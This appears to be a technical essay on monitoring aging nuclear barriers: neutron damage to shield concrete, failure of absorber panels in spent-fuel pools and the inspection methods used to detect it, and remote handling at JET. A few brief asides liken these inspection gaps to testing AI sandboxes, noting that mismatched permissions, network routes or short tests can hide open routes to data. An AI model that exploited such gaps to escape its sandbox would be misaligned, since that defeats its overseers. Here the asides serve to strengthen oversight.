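Engineers commonly take 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre as the level at which damage to concrete may begin. Both shields pass this level within 40 years if engineers count all neutrons above 0.1 MeV, but neither reaches it in 80 years if they count only those above 1 MeV.

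### Where the threshold came from

The figure of 10¹⁹ comes from a 1978 compilation of test results by Hilsdorf, Kropp and Koch. According to the 2016 study by Remec and colleagues, the compilation concluded that this fluence may reduce the compressive and tensile strength of some concretes and markedly increase their volume. The compilation did not specify which neutron energies the fluence included.

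Kontani and colleagues later re-examined the data and found that most of the results above 3 × 10¹⁹ came from samples irradiated at more than 100°C, and from materials, such as aluminous cement, that are not typical of power plants. Designers keep shield concrete below about 65°C. The three-loop shield in the table stays just under 3 × 10¹⁹ even after 80 years, but the two-loop shield is well above it by 60 years, so the evidence is weakest at the highest projected exposures. *Radiation Damage In Reactor Cavity Concrete* (Rosseel, Wall and colleagues, 2014) places Kontani's concern about the data mainly above 5 × 10¹⁹, which the two-loop shield also passes by 80 years.

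Kontani's finding weakens the evidence for the strength loss but does not show that typical concrete would lose less strength. Heat can dry and crack the paste, which would make the old tests overstate the loss. But Le Pape also reports that quartz swells more slowly at higher temperatures, which would make them understate it.

Rosseel and colleagues describe a larger database, with about 300 measurements of compressive strength compared with about 30 in Hilsdorf's. It suggests that strength declines at fluences above 2 × 10¹⁹, with an average loss of about half at 10²⁰. Most of the tests above 10¹⁹ were again hotter than 100°C. Many of the highest fluences also include only neutrons above 1 MeV. Remec and colleagues point out that including neutrons down to 0.1 MeV would raise these fluences roughly tenfold, so the strength loss predicted for an actual shield would be smaller.

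### How deep the damage may go

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since tried to estimate damage starting with the minerals. Sabatino and colleagues compared irradiated and unirradiated samples of several Japanese rocks, using three-dimensional X-ray scans and software that identified the cracks. The sandstones had cracked most, followed by a tuff (a rock made of volcanic ash), and the limestone had cracked least. The sandstones were only 24 to 47 per cent quartz, and feldspars made up much of the rest. This fits the idea that mixtures of minerals that swell unequally are especially damaging.

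The same report estimates how deep damage would go into a shield, using a simplified model and many random combinations of rock and concrete properties. With a typical share of aggregate, the average depth was about 8 centimetres. The steel reinforcing bars lie about 7.6 centimetres from the inner surface. At a fluence of 6 × 10¹⁹, close to the highest projected for any American reactor after 80 years, the probability that damage would pass the bars was 0.58.

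Le Pape and colleagues simulated a wall two metres thick with a steel liner, using two models. The particle model represents the stones as thousands of separate particles and follows the cracks between them, while the continuous model treats the concrete as a continuous material. After 40, 60 and 80 years, the particle model gave damage depths of about 8, 10 and 11 centimetres, and the continuous model 6, 9 and 11. In the particle model, cracks at the surface opened by more than a millimetre, and the concrete there could carry almost no load. They recommend that engineers using the continuous model assume the damaged layer has no compressive strength.

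The simulations also included a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a broken pipe sends steam into the gap between the vessel and the shield. In one scenario, the air in the gap went from 45°C to about 97°C in half a minute. The concrete expanded as it heated, which deepened the damage by about 10 millimetres in a shield already exposed to 20 or 40 years of full-power operation. The increase is small, but the calculation left out the mechanical force of the pipe break.

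Le Pape and colleagues present the study only as a demonstration of the method. They assumed an aggregate that was 92 per cent quartz and ignored any speeding up of creep, the slow deformation that relieves stress in the paste. Both choices tend to exaggerate the damage. However, they modelled a reactor with four coolant loops, and such plants usually expose their shields to fewer neutrons than those with two or three.

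Damage at the depth of the reinforcing bars matters because reinforced concrete works only if the steel and concrete grip each other. The NRC's *Irradiation Effects on Reinforced Concrete Structures* (2025) reports the first irradiation test of this grip. Oak Ridge and a Czech research centre kept small concrete cylinders with embedded bars in a research reactor for about 800 days, exposing them to about 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre. The researchers heated a companion set to the same temperatures without radiation, to separate the effects of heat and radiation. Grip strength varied with the square root of the concrete's remaining compressive strength. By that rule, concrete that has lost half its compressive strength still holds its bars with about 70 per cent of the original grip.

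### Concrete from retired reactors

Samples from dismantled plants aged under real conditions, but few have had enough exposure. *Analysis of irradiated concrete* (Lindqvist, Flansbjer and Hansson, 2016), a study for the Swedish research body Energiforsk, found no loss of mechanical properties and no swelling due to radiation in drilled cores. The NRC's *Summary Report of the International Concrete Harvesting Workshop*, on a workshop held in October 2024, covers several other cases. Three cores from FiR 1, a Finnish research reactor, also showed no significant effect, but the fluence was only 5.57 × 10¹⁶, about 1/180 of the supposed threshold.

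The concrete in the biological shield at Hamaoka 1 in Japan had grown stronger over the decades. Its interior was about twice as strong as the outer part, because minerals in the sand had reacted with the cement to form new, stronger compounds. However, Hamaoka 1 is a boiling water reactor, and shields in reactors of this type should stay below 10¹⁹ even after 80 years.

The best prospect so far is Ringhals 2 in Sweden, a pressurised water reactor that ran for 43 years. *Initial Characterization of Unirradiated Concrete and Summary of Stainless Steel Weld Harvesting* (Sabatino, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which Oak Ridge posted in May 2026, gives the owner's calculation that fluence exceeded 10¹⁹ to a depth of 5 centimetres. Oak Ridge has examined only two cores, neither of which received significant radiation. Most of the stones consist mainly of feldspar and quartz, with quartz at 30 to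 38 per cent, and several contain pyrite, an iron mineral that may oxidise under radiation. These results provide a baseline for the irradiated cores, which have yet to be drilled from the wall. The report recommends drilling several about half a metre apart, because a core can break if the drill hits a reinforcing bar.

Other plants have provided less evidence so far. At San Onofre in California, an NRC report found that radiation exposure and quartz-rich stone both made the shield susceptible to damage, but the cores tested came from the unirradiated walls of a steam generator room. At Fessenheim in France, workers cannot reach the inner face of the shield until they remove the reactor vessel, which the owner does not expect to happen before 2032.

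### Strength and shielding

A biological shield in a pressurised water reactor often has to support the reactor vessel as well as stop radiation, and the two abilities can decline separately. Cracked concrete may be too weak to carry a load while still containing nearly all the atoms that stop neutrons. Most cracks in the simulations run parallel to the inner face of the wall, so a neutron travelling outwards crosses them and cannot stream along them. Le Pape describes an exception in a Czech model of a Russian-designed shield, where vertical cracks spread down from the top, at a point where the wall becomes thinner.

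Shielding weakens more if the damaged layer falls off. According to Le Pape, the number of fast neutrons drops tenfold over roughly 20 centimetres of concrete. If a wall two metres thick lost its inner 11 centimetres, about 3.5 times as many fast neutrons would get through, though the wall would still stop all but a few in ten billion.

Drying could do more harm without leaving a visible crack. If water loss increased the tenfold distance from 20 to 22 centimetres throughout the same wall, about eight times as many fast neutrons would get through. That example is severe, because thick walls dry unevenly and a steel liner traps moisture. But drying also exposes deeper stone to damage. Le Pape writes that no model yet fully combines radiation, moisture and the splitting of water.

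Engineers planning for longer operation sometimes say that shields in service have shown no serious loss of shielding performance, and none of the core tests contradicts them. Their observation is much weaker evidence against a gradual loss than against a very large one, which would probably show up in routine dose measurements outside the wall. Participants at the NRC workshop heard that no surveillance programme monitors irradiated concrete in working light-water reactors, whereas operators can check neutron absorbers with sample coupons. Remec and colleagues add that plants do not routinely monitor the radiation inside their shields.

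Japanese regulators require tests of the strength and shielding capacity of concrete from plants due to run beyond 40 years. At Sendai 1, after 40 years, the average strength was above the design standard and the average density was slightly above the design value. But the density test measures dry density, which excludes free water, so it can show that the solid material is still there but not how much moisture, and with it hydrogen, the wall has lost.

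### What a fast test leaves out

An accelerated test reproduces the total exposure in less time. A feasibility study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory confirmed that it is difficult to irradiate concrete under the conditions of a power reactor. In recent Japanese experiments at the Czech LVR-15 reactor, rock samples received neutrons at a rate high enough to reach 10¹⁹ within a month, whereas the most exposed part of the two-loop shield would take about 14 years.

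In the Japanese experiments, rock swelled more per neutron when the neutrons arrived faster. The researchers suggest that slower irradiation gives displaced atoms time to partly return to an orderly arrangement. The rate also mattered in the NRC's 800-day test. Accelerated tests therefore probably overestimate swelling in service, although nobody yet knows by how much. Slower tests can also be unrealistic. The 800-day samples received neutrons only about ten times as fast as a shield does, but their gamma dose was about a billion grays, at least two and a half times what a shield is expected to receive in 80 years.

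The paste also needs time to adjust to the swelling stones. In a British experiment from 1971, cement grout crept roughly ten times as fast in a reactor as it had before irradiation. If that holds for shields, the paste may stretch around the stones instead of cracking. Le Pape considers this plausible because recently irradiated samples showed less surface cracking than expected from their swelling. However, the evidence for faster creep comes from a single publication.

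In shields whose liners keep them damp, radiation could also start alkali–silica reaction, a slow process in which dissolved silica forms a gel that swells and cracks concrete. In ion-beam experiments, which imitate neutron damage, irradiated quartz dissolved about 200 times faster than intact quartz in a solution as alkaline as the water in cement. The later stages of the reaction under radiation remain largely unstudied.

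Predicting long-term corrosion from short tests is risky. After eight months of gamma irradiation, steel bars in mortar were corroding at about 5 micrometres a year, ten times the rate in unirradiated samples. If that rate continued for 80 years, each bar would lose about 0.44 millimetres of its diameter. In a different experiment, steel wire in an oxygen-free solution at a low gamma dose rate initially corroded at more than 10 micrometres a year, but within about six months the rate fell to the same level as without radiation. A prediction based on the first week of that experiment would have greatly overestimated the damage.

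Accelerated tests are more dependable for comparing materials. They show that quartz swells far more than calcite, and that sandstone is riskier than limestone where fluence will be high. They are much less informative about drying, which matters most for shielding, because a higher neutron flux does not speed it up. Short tests of AI sandboxes may likewise fail to represent months of deployment.

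Cores from a retired shield could settle much of the uncertainty about swelling. Rosseel and colleagues point out that fluence falls with depth, so slices of a single core will have received very different exposures. With one good core from Ringhals 2, researchers could plot strength against fluence for concrete irradiated over 43 years.

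## Inspection records of barriers in service

Shield concrete in working reactors goes largely unmonitored, but American plants have spent decades inspecting a similar barrier, the neutron absorber panels in their used-fuel pools. The panels stand between the fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, and prevent a chain reaction. The pool water provides the shielding, and the NRC's *Spent Fuel Pools* states that at least 20 feet of it covers the fuel.

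Haley (2012) explains in *Boraflex, RACKLIFE, and BADGER*, a review for the NRC, that early storage racks prevented a chain reaction simply by keeping the fuel assemblies about 50 centimetres apart. But the United States suspended reprocessing in 1976 and never opened a national repository, so the pools began to fill up. To fit more fuel, plants installed racks with absorber panels. These racks could hold at least five times as many assemblies, packed almost as tightly as in a reactor.

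Engineers measure the danger of a chain reaction with the multiplication factor, k-effective, which is the average number of new fissions each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k-effective is below 1. The NRC generally requires pools to stay at or below 0.95, which leaves a margin of at least 0.05.

### How Boraflex fails

Boraflex is a silicone rubber filled with boron carbide powder, which makes up about half its weight. It was cheap and easy to install, and about 75 pools worldwide used it at its peak. A panel is at most about 3 millimetres thick and nearly 4 metres tall, and sits in a narrow cavity behind a thin steel plate.

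Gamma rays from the fuel first make the panel shrink. They knock hydrogen atoms and other small groups off the polymer's long chains, and the damaged chains bond to each other. The panel becomes harder, denser and up to about 4 per cent shorter. If glue or a bent plate holds it in place, the tension can tear it, leaving gaps that are mostly 2.5 to 5 centimetres wide. Shrinkage stops at a dose of about 100 million grays, because the new bonds eventually prevent more from forming.

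The panels lose no boron when gaps form, but the gaps give neutrons a clear path between assemblies. The effect depends heavily on their height. Haley cites calculations in which every panel in the rack had a gap of 10 centimetres. With all the gaps at mid-height, k-effective rose by 0.037, about three-quarters of the margin, but it rose by only 0.011 when the gaps were at different heights, as inspectors had found them in one pool.

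Water causes the second and more serious kind of damage. Radiation keeps breaking the polymer chains after shrinkage has stopped, and the rubber gradually turns into a form of silica that dissolves slightly in water. As the silica dissolves, it releases the boron carbide particles. The loss can also speed up, because a panel thins fastest where the most water flows past it, and the thinning makes room for more water.

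The dissolution slows down as silica builds up in the water around the panel. Haley gives the rate as:

S = λ(1 − R/R_eq)

S is the rate at which the panel releases silica. λ, the rate in silica-free water, depends on the temperature and the panel's gamma dose. R is the concentration of dissolved silica beside the panel, and R_eq is the highest concentration the water can hold. If R is 80 per cent of R_eq, the panel dissolves at a fifth of its rate in silica-free water. If a purification system then removes silica from the pool until R is 40 per cent of R_eq, the panel dissolves three times as fast.

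Operators still have good reason to remove the silica, since it can pass into the reactor during refuelling and impair heat transfer from the fuel. Other remedies involve similar conflicts. The NRC's *Boraflex Degradation In Spent Fuel Pool Storage (Generic Letter 96-04)* (1996) recommends keeping pools as cool as practical, because silica dissolves more slowly in cool water, but warns that extra cooling may require a faster flow, which would force more water past the panels.

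Purification also removes evidence of the damage. By 1984, silica levels were rising in some pools, and plants eventually spent tens of thousands of dollars a month on filters and resins. Nobody connected the silica with Boraflex in print until 1987. Pools at boiling water reactors show a smaller rise because their purification systems remove silica better. A low silica reading there may mean that the panels are sound, or only that the purification works well. These pools also lack the dissolved boron that provides a second layer of protection in pools at pressurised water reactors.

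### When coupons and racks disagree

Most plants monitor their panels with surveillance coupons, small samples of the same material that hang in the pool near the fuel. Every few years, workers remove some coupons and measure their size, weight, hardness and ability to absorb neutrons. Plants can also test the racks themselves. In blackness testing, a technician lowers a neutron source and a detector into a storage cell. Neutrons pass through the panel, slow down in the water beyond it and scatter back. An intact panel absorbs most of them on the way back, so a high count means some of the absorber is missing.

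In August 1993, workers at the Palisades plant in Michigan found that some Boraflex coupons had lost as much as 90 per cent of their material. Blackness tests of the racks showed no similar damage. The coupons were bolted between two steel strips that left much of their surface open to flowing water, while the panels in the racks sat in nearly watertight enclosures.

Haley traces such mismatches to the design of the coupon programmes. Engineers had expected radiation to be the main threat and had treated contact with water as a separate, secondary matter. Some plants moved their coupons next to the freshest fuel at every refuelling, sometimes giving the coupons more than ten times the dose of the racks, but did not reproduce the flow of water around the panels. The opposite error can also occur, when well-protected coupons stay sound while the panels dissolve. Tests on a copy of an AI sandbox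 could likewise mislead in either direction if the copy's permissions or network routes differ from those of the sandbox in use.

Racks at other plants showed damage. In August 1994, the South Texas Project tested 37 storage cells and found gaps or local loss of boron in 20. Operators had deliberately given eight cells a high gamma dose, and in five of these the damaged stretches were 0.9 to 1.4 metres long. The plant's owner restricted the use of the damaged cells. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-38* (1995), the owner also cited calculations that the fuel would keep its 5 per cent margin without Boraflex if the water contained at least 2,500 parts per million of boron. Such pools normally contained about 2,000, and the rules at the time let plants count dissolved boron only in accidents.

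In December 1994, workers at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska took apart racks they were replacing and inspected two cells that had received the most intense gamma radiation since 1983. One panel had kept only 40 per cent of its Boraflex, while another in the same cell had lost none. Haley's account of dose explains only part of this difference, because panels around one cell share the fuel inside it but have different fuel on their other sides. Differences in water flow may account for much of the rest.

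Neither set of results shows how common the damage was across a whole pool. South Texas had included cells with accelerated exposure in its tests, so 20 out of 37 is probably too high an estimate for the pool. At Fort Calhoun, workers who saw the other racks during disposal reported that the vast majority of cells had not lost much Boraflex. Testing the cells most likely to be damaged is a good way to find damage early, but estimating its extent also requires a random sample.

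### Carborundum at Palisades

Palisades had a more serious problem with another absorber in its pool, Carborundum, which holds boron carbide in a hard phenolic resin. The plant installed racks containing plates of it between 1979 and 1981. *Monitoring Degradation of Phenolic Resin-Based Neutron Absorbers in Spent Nuclear Fuel Pools* (Hiser, Pulvirenti and Al-Sheikhly, 2013) reports that the designers meant the cavities around the plates to be watertight, but radiation made the resin give off gas, which pushed the steel walls outwards. Workers drilled vent holes about 5 millimetres across. Even so, bulging walls interfered with fuel movement 14 times between 1988 and 2007. The holes also let pool water reach the resin, so the repair may have contributed to another problem.

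In 2005, while seeking to extend the plant's licence, the owner presented two pieces of evidence that the plates were sound. The pool water had contained very little organic carbon since 2000, typically less than 0.2 parts per million, which suggested that the resin was not breaking down. Coupons of the same material at another plant also showed no significant damage. To gain the NRC's approval, the owner also promised to measure some of the panels directly.

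Those measurements, in July 2008, showed that several panels had only about a third of their original boron-10 left. The plant could no longer demonstrate that its pool met the limit. According to NRC Generic Letter 2016-01 (2016), nobody could tell when the loss had begun or how fast it had progressed, because the plant had not routinely tested how well the panels absorbed neutrons. The NRC resolved the matter by approving a new licence condition, under which the plant stopped relying on the Carborundum and restricted where it placed fuel.

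The water test probably failed because much of the resin had turned into gas or stayed inside the racks. The other plant's coupons may have failed as a guide because rack designs differ in how much water they let in. Gamma dose did not predict the loss either. In follow-up measurements of 60 panels in 2009, some low-dose panels had lost a great deal of boron and some high-dose panels had lost little. Engineers therefore could not use dose to choose which panels to test next, and they could not infer the condition of untested panels from the results.

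Carborundum had passed a test before it went into service. The manufacturer exposed 930 samples to gamma rays from used fuel at Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor, up to a dose of a billion grays in about 100 days. Plate samples lost 5.5 per cent of their weight, and a thinner, fibreglass-reinforced version lost 20 per cent of its weight and 15 per cent of its boron. At Palisades, some plates had lost more than half their boron after about 100 million grays, a tenth of the maximum test dose.

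Hiser and colleagues give two reasons why the test was too lenient. When radiation arrives very quickly, broken polymer chains are more likely to bond with each other than to react with oxygen, so each gray does less damage. The samples also spent only about 100 days in water, whereas panels in service spend decades in it. Accelerated tests of shield concrete probably overstate the damage, so speeding up a test can lead to either an underestimate or an overestimate.

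### A prediction code and a gauge

A typical pool contains 3,000 to 8,000 panels, far too many to measure individually. For Boraflex, engineers therefore developed RACKLIFE, a computer code that estimates how much boron each panel has lost. *The RACKLIFE Boraflex Rack Life Extension Computer Code* (Haley, Lindquist and Kline, 1997) sets out its theory, so Haley had helped to develop the code before writing the NRC review.

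Engineers enter the history of the fuel beside each panel, the temperature and acidity of the pool, and the efficiency of its purification system. The code calculates each panel's gamma dose from the fuel history, then calculates how much silica all the panels should have released. Engineers compare this result with the silica level measured in the pool and adjust the escape coefficient, which represents how easily water passes between the panel cavities and the pool, until the two agree. The adjusted code estimates the average boron loss for each panel and projects future loss.

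This adjustment removes much of the error but not all of it. In Haley's simulation of one hypothetical panel, a temperature that was wrong by 11°C for ten years produced an uncertainty of 60 per cent in the estimated loss, which fell to 31 per cent after the adjustment. The silica level is also a single total for the whole pool, so many different patterns of damage could produce the same level.

RACKLIFE works best while a panel is thinning fairly evenly, up to an average loss of about 20 per cent. Its predictions become less reliable as the loss grows and the panel becomes more dangerous. Above about 40 per cent, most of the loss comes from wide gaps and from channels that the water has cut, and the panel's average does not show where they are.

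Plants check the RACKLIFE code with BADGER, the Boron-10 Areal Density Gauge for Evaluating Racks. Technicians lower a neutron source into one storage cell and four detectors into the next, with the panel in between. They count the neutrons that get through, raise the equipment 5 centimetres and count again. A full scan gives a grid of 288 readings, which can reveal a local hole that RACKLIFE would average away. The technicians convert the counts into amounts of boron-10 by comparing them with counts through panels whose boron-10 content is known.

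The gauge itself is a source of error. A 2012 assessment by Oak Ridge identified more than 40 factors that could affect its readings, including misalignment of the source and detectors, which could cause an error of up to 40 per cent. The manufacturer later redesigned the equipment, and Oak Ridge observed the new version at the closed Zion plant in Illinois in December 2014. *Addressing Uncertainties in “SuperBADGER” Measurements at the ZION Nuclear Power Plant* (Chapman and Croft, 2019) puts the misalignment error below 10 per cent and estimates a 10 per cent variation between results when technicians dismantled the equipment and brought it back later. Oak Ridge could not determine the total uncertainty because it lacked some of the data it needed.

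Even with a perfect gauge, an inspection can miss damaged panels because technicians measure only a small sample. *Neutron Absorber Material Degradation*, a set of NRC presentations (Hiland and Wong, 2012), reports that they typically measure 30 to 60 panels in one campaign, or between about 0.4 and 2 per cent of a pool. Suppose that 50 of a pool's 5,000 panels are badly damaged. If technicians choose 60 panels at random, they have about a 55 per cent chance of missing every damaged one.

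For Boraflex, engineers can improve the odds of finding damage by using RACKLIFE to choose the panels with the greatest predicted loss. But the measurements then depend partly on the prediction. If the code misses a damaged area because its assumptions about water flow are wrong, technicians may not measure there. Measuring some randomly chosen panels as well would partly guard against this. After the Palisades results, engineers had no reliable prediction to guide the choice of Carborundum panels.

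### Peach Bottom and Turkey Point

In 2010, the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania used the RACKLIFE code to conclude that the Boraflex in its pools would provide enough safety margin until 2014. The NRC reviewed the analysis and found that the owner had projected the rate of loss inaccurately and made several overly optimistic assumptions. When the owner repeated the analysis, it found that several panels had already fallen below the required level.

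The owner stopped using several storage cells, moved fuel to restore the margin and tightened controls on the affected cells. The NRC cited the owner for failing to prevent the panels from falling below the limit. The plant later installed new absorber inserts and stopped relying on Boraflex. The fault lay partly in the assumptions that the owner fed into RACKLIFE, and a second analysis exposed the problem, so the case doesn't show that the program is useless. But a forecast that gives a date several years away can also make checking it seem less urgent.

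The NRC had approved a plan to replace the Boraflex at Turkey Point Unit 3 in Florida with a combination of control-rod assemblies, inserts made of a newer absorber called Metamic, and rules for mixing more and less reactive fuel. In September 2009, the owner reported that it could not fully carry out the plan because it had problems obtaining the inserts. Meanwhile, the Boraflex continued to deteriorate.

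The NRC cited the owner for three violations and proposed a $70,000 fine. The owner raised the boron concentration in the water as one of several temporary measures, and later obtained approval for new storage patterns. The plant had a remedy before its calculated margin ran out, but had not allowed enough time to put it in place. An inspection schedule therefore needs to leave time to repair damage as well as detect it.

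### Why an average can hide a dangerous group

An inspector who knows the average loss for a whole pool may still not know whether the pool is safe. The NRC explains in its 2016 letter that as few as four neighbouring assemblies may be enough to sustain a chain reaction. Sound panels on the other side of the pool would not prevent this, because it depends on the panels and water around those assemblies.

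In a hypothetical pool with 5,000 panels, four assemblies form a square with one panel between each adjacent pair. If those four panels have lost 80 per cent of their boron and all the others have lost 5 per cent, the average loss for the pool is 5.06 per cent. The pool's report would look almost identical to one for a pool with a uniform loss of 5 per cent.

Averages also mislead because the danger rises faster as more absorber is lost. In the NRC presentations, k-effective changes relatively little until a panel has lost about half of its absorber. It begins to rise faster at about 60 per cent loss and rises steeply above 70 per cent. Two panels that have each lost 40 per cent are therefore much safer than one intact panel and one that has lost 80 per cent, although the average loss is the same. The same was true of the shield wall with thick and thin halves.

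This suggests recording the worst group of neighbouring panels as well as the average. It also makes fuel placement part of the barrier. Plants can leave alternate cells empty around damaged panels, or put older, less reactive fuel there. Some plants put their freshest fuel in certain racks and let those racks deteriorate so that others would last longer. They arranged the fuel in a checkerboard pattern, spaced so that the absorber was unnecessary. This protects the pool only if workers keep to the pattern.

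The AI equivalent of a pool-wide average would be the share of an organisation's sandboxes that pass inspection. That share could be high even if one sandbox had an open route to important data.

### Evidence that the problem is manageable

In 1996, after the findings at Palisades, South Texas and Fort Calhoun, the NRC concluded that no safety concern required immediate action. Boraflex seemed to dissolve gradually and locally, and high silica levels gave advance warning. The safety calculations also assumed fuel more reactive than most of the fuel in storage. The NRC still required plants that used Boraflex to report on its condition within 120 days and explain what they would do if they could not maintain the margin.

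That judgment was reasonable for the short term. None of the reports on these pools describes an actual chain reaction, and plants had several ways to compensate for lost boron. But the expectation that the water would show a clear warning proved wrong for Carborundum, and Peach Bottom was still unprepared for the slow loss of Boraflex 14 years later.

Boral, a metal absorber, has a much better record. It consists of boron carbide and aluminium between two sheets of aluminium. Water can enter small pores at the edges and corrode the metal inside, which releases hydrogen and raises blisters on the surface. In 2003, the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire found blisters on its coupons, but neutron tests showed no loss of boron-10. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, coupons with a few small blisters in 2002 had many by 2007.

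Blisters can still matter because some racks have a layer of water between two panels that slows neutrons and makes them easier to absorb, and a blister can push some of that water aside. Blisters can also make fuel harder to move. *Strategy for Managing the Long-Term Use of Boral® in Spent Fuel Storage* (2012), from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research organisation, reports that corrosion had caused no significant loss or movement of boron-10, and that no known mechanism would do so. The company that makes BADGER prepared the report. The report recommends continued monitoring because the racks may have to last 80 to 100 years, far longer than the period that corrosion tests had represented.

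Later research supported this confidence in Boral. EPRI Journal's *Years of EPRI Research Equip Nuclear Plant Operators to Safely Store Used* describes a modelling study in which the blisters and pits seen so far had no measurable effect on the panels' performance, and a five-year accelerated corrosion test that found no significant damage. At Zion, researchers removed coupons and full panels after 22 years in the pool. Both were in very good condition, and the coupons accurately represented the panels. The Zion results are stronger evidence than a coupon test alone, because the researchers could examine the actual barrier in a laboratory.

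The Zion project was less favourable to the gauge. According to the EPRI Journal, measurements in the pool contained large errors and suggested damage in panels that were sound. Chapman and Croft, who apparently analysed the same campaign, were more positive about the improved equipment. The two accounts may be compatible. When nearly all the panels are sound, most of the alarms from even a fairly accurate gauge will be false, and the cost of investigating them may lead a plant to prefer coupons.

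EPRI has also developed a programme that would let pools without coupons use results from similar pools elsewhere. Palisades had tried a similar approach, with bad results. EPRI's version is more careful because it compares water chemistry, age and absorber material across many pools, and it initially covers only Boral. But experience with Boraflex and Carborundum suggests that it should also compare how much water reaches the panels, because the same absorber can age very differently in another rack.

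### The High Flux Isotope Reactor vessel

Neutrons make steel more brittle over time, so the operators of Oak Ridge's High Flux Isotope Reactor placed steel specimens near the wall of its steel pressure vessel, which holds the cooling water. They periodically removed some specimens to test their toughness. In November 1986, before any failure of the vessel, the tests showed that the steel was becoming brittle faster than predicted.

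The operators shut the reactor down for more than two years while engineers reassessed the vessel and the way the plant was run. They restarted it in 1989 with the power limit reduced from 100 megawatts to 85 and other changes to protect the vessel. Researchers first tried to explain the embrittlement by the vessel's low temperature and the low rate at which neutrons reached it. Later work at Oak Ridge pointed instead to gamma rays. These usually contribute little to the embrittlement of a reactor vessel, but here they were so intense compared with the fast neutrons that they displaced more atoms in the steel than the neutrons did.

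The specimens showed the damage even though nobody had identified its cause, because they were made of similar steel and received much the same mixture of radiation as the vessel wall. The Boraflex coupons at Palisades were made of the same material as the panels, but water could reach the coupons much more easily.

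## Maintenance records: activation, remote handling and entry control

When an inspection finds a damaged part in a reactor, neutrons may have made that part radioactive, so the workers who repair or replace it can face a hazard that control room operators don't. Engineers can calculate much of this hazard before they build the reactor.

### How radioactive a part becomes

While a reactor runs, neutrons keep creating radioactive nuclei in the parts around it, and those nuclei start to decay as soon as they form. The activity of a part, which is the number of its nuclei that decay each second, is:

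A = Nσφ × [1 − exp(−λT)] × exp(−λt)

N is the number of nuclei that neutrons can activate in the part, and σ is the cross section of one such nucleus. The flux, φ, is the number of neutrons that cross each square centimetre per second. T is how long the reactor ran, and t is the time since it stopped. The decay constant, λ, is 0.693 divided by the half-life.

Nσφ is the rate at which neutrons create radioactive nuclei. During operation, the activity climbs towards this value and levels off when as many nuclei decay each second as neutrons create. After shutdown, the activity falls by half in every half-life, as the last term describes. The formula assumes that the flux is constant and that the part keeps nearly all of its original nuclei.

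Cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about 5.3 years, is often the most troublesome activation product in steel. A kilogram of steel with 0.05 per cent ordinary cobalt contains half a gram of it, or about 5.1 × 10²¹ atoms. Each atom has a cross section of about 37 barns for slow neutrons, more than a hundred times that of hydrogen. In a flux of 10¹⁰ slow neutrons per square centimetre per second, the activity can rise to about 1.9 billion becquerels (decays per second).

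After ten years of operation, the steel has reached 73 per cent of that ceiling, or 1.4 billion becquerels. After twenty years it would reach 93 per cent. If the steel absorbed none of its own gamma rays, a worker standing a metre from this one kilogram would receive roughly half a millisievert an hour. The worker would reach the American annual limit for radiation workers, 50 millisieverts, in about 100 hours, but real components can weigh many tonnes. After shutdown the activity falls slowly, by 12 per cent in the first year and by a factor of ten in nearly 18 years.

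### Ways to reduce it

The designer can reduce N by buying purer steel. If the supplier cuts the cobalt from 0.05 to 0.005 per cent, the cobalt-60 falls tenfold on the first day, the same reduction as the 18-year wait gives. Even pure steel can become a source of cobalt-60 if it contains nickel, because fast neutrons can turn nickel into cobalt-60. Low-activation steels for fusion machines therefore leave out nickel, molybdenum and niobium as far as possible and use elements such as tungsten, vanadium and tantalum. Plants also try to avoid hard cobalt alloys in valves, because these wear away and the coolant carries the particles through the core, then leaves the activated cobalt in pipes far from it.

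Extra shielding between the neutron source and the part reduces φ. One more tenth-value layer cuts the activation tenfold, if there is room for it.

Operators can also run the machine so that it produces fewer neutrons. The Joint European Torus (JET), a large fusion experiment in England, started up in 1984 and for years ran mainly on hydrogen and deuterium. Rolfe (1999), in *Teleoperation in use at the Joint European Torus*, explains that the operators avoided producing large amounts of fusion energy so that people could still go inside and make changes by hand.

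How much waiting helps depends on which radioactive nuclei are present. The NRC's guide to controlling access to high-radiation areas, revised in 2006, covers detectors that have been inside a reactor core. Just after withdrawal, a detector may give off more than 10,000 rads an hour (for gamma rays, the rad, rem and roentgen are nearly equal, and 100 rem is one sievert). After about three days, the dose rate at its surface can fall to between 1 and 10 rads an hour. By then the short-lived nuclei have decayed, so another three days would lower the rate much less. The choice of material therefore affects how long people must wait, as it did with the water and sodium coolants of early submarines.

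### The 1998 exchange at JET

In late 1997, JET's operators ran experiments with deuterium and tritium, a mixture that releases many energetic neutrons when it fuses. At the start of the shutdown that followed, the dose rate inside the vessel was 4.5 millisieverts an hour. According to Rolfe, a worker inside would have received JET's annual allowance within two hours. According to the study of ITER's inspection system, ITER's designers were working to 10 microsieverts an hour for workers a day after shutdown. The rate inside JET was about 450 times that.

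JET's research plan required a new divertor, the channel at the bottom of the vessel that controls impurities in the hot gas, before the vessel's radioactivity had time to fall. Over 15 weeks, operators removed 144 divertor modules and installed 192 of a different shape without anyone going inside. They finished on time at the end of May 1998.

A jointed boom 10 metres long carried a two-armed manipulator called Mascot into the vessel through a port. An operator in the control room moved a matching pair of arms and could feel forces on Mascot's arms as small as the weight of about 100 grams. Each arm could lift 20 kilograms. The operator watched through cameras on the arms and around the vessel. Outside the vessel, dose rates were low enough for people to do 95 per cent of the work by hand.

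*Operational Experience from the JET Remote Handling Tile Exchange* (Cusack, Brown and colleagues, 1998) describes how the operators prepared. Each operator was trained and certified on a particular piece of equipment, which only certified operators could use. They then rehearsed the tasks in a full-size mock-up of the vessel, including how to recover from a failed joint or arm. The best operators were the workshop technicians who maintained the equipment. Each team had one operator for the boom, one for Mascot, an engineer who made sure they followed the procedures, and a deputy who adjusted the cameras and kept the log.

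The Mascot operator typically needed a 15-minute rest during four hours of continuous operation because of eye strain or aching hands. The planners had added 20 per cent to the schedule for fatigue and equipment faults, and Cusack and colleagues found the extra time necessary.

Rolfe compares the speed of remote and manual work:

| Task | Remote handling | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Installing divertor modules | 0.55 an hour | 0.38 an hour (older design, 1996) |
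| Replacing small electrical sockets | 4 an hour | 8 an hour (estimate) |
| Inner-wall tiles | 2.1 an hour | 5 an hour |
| Full inspection of the vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Three-dimensional survey of the divertor | 32 hours | 20 hours (estimate) |

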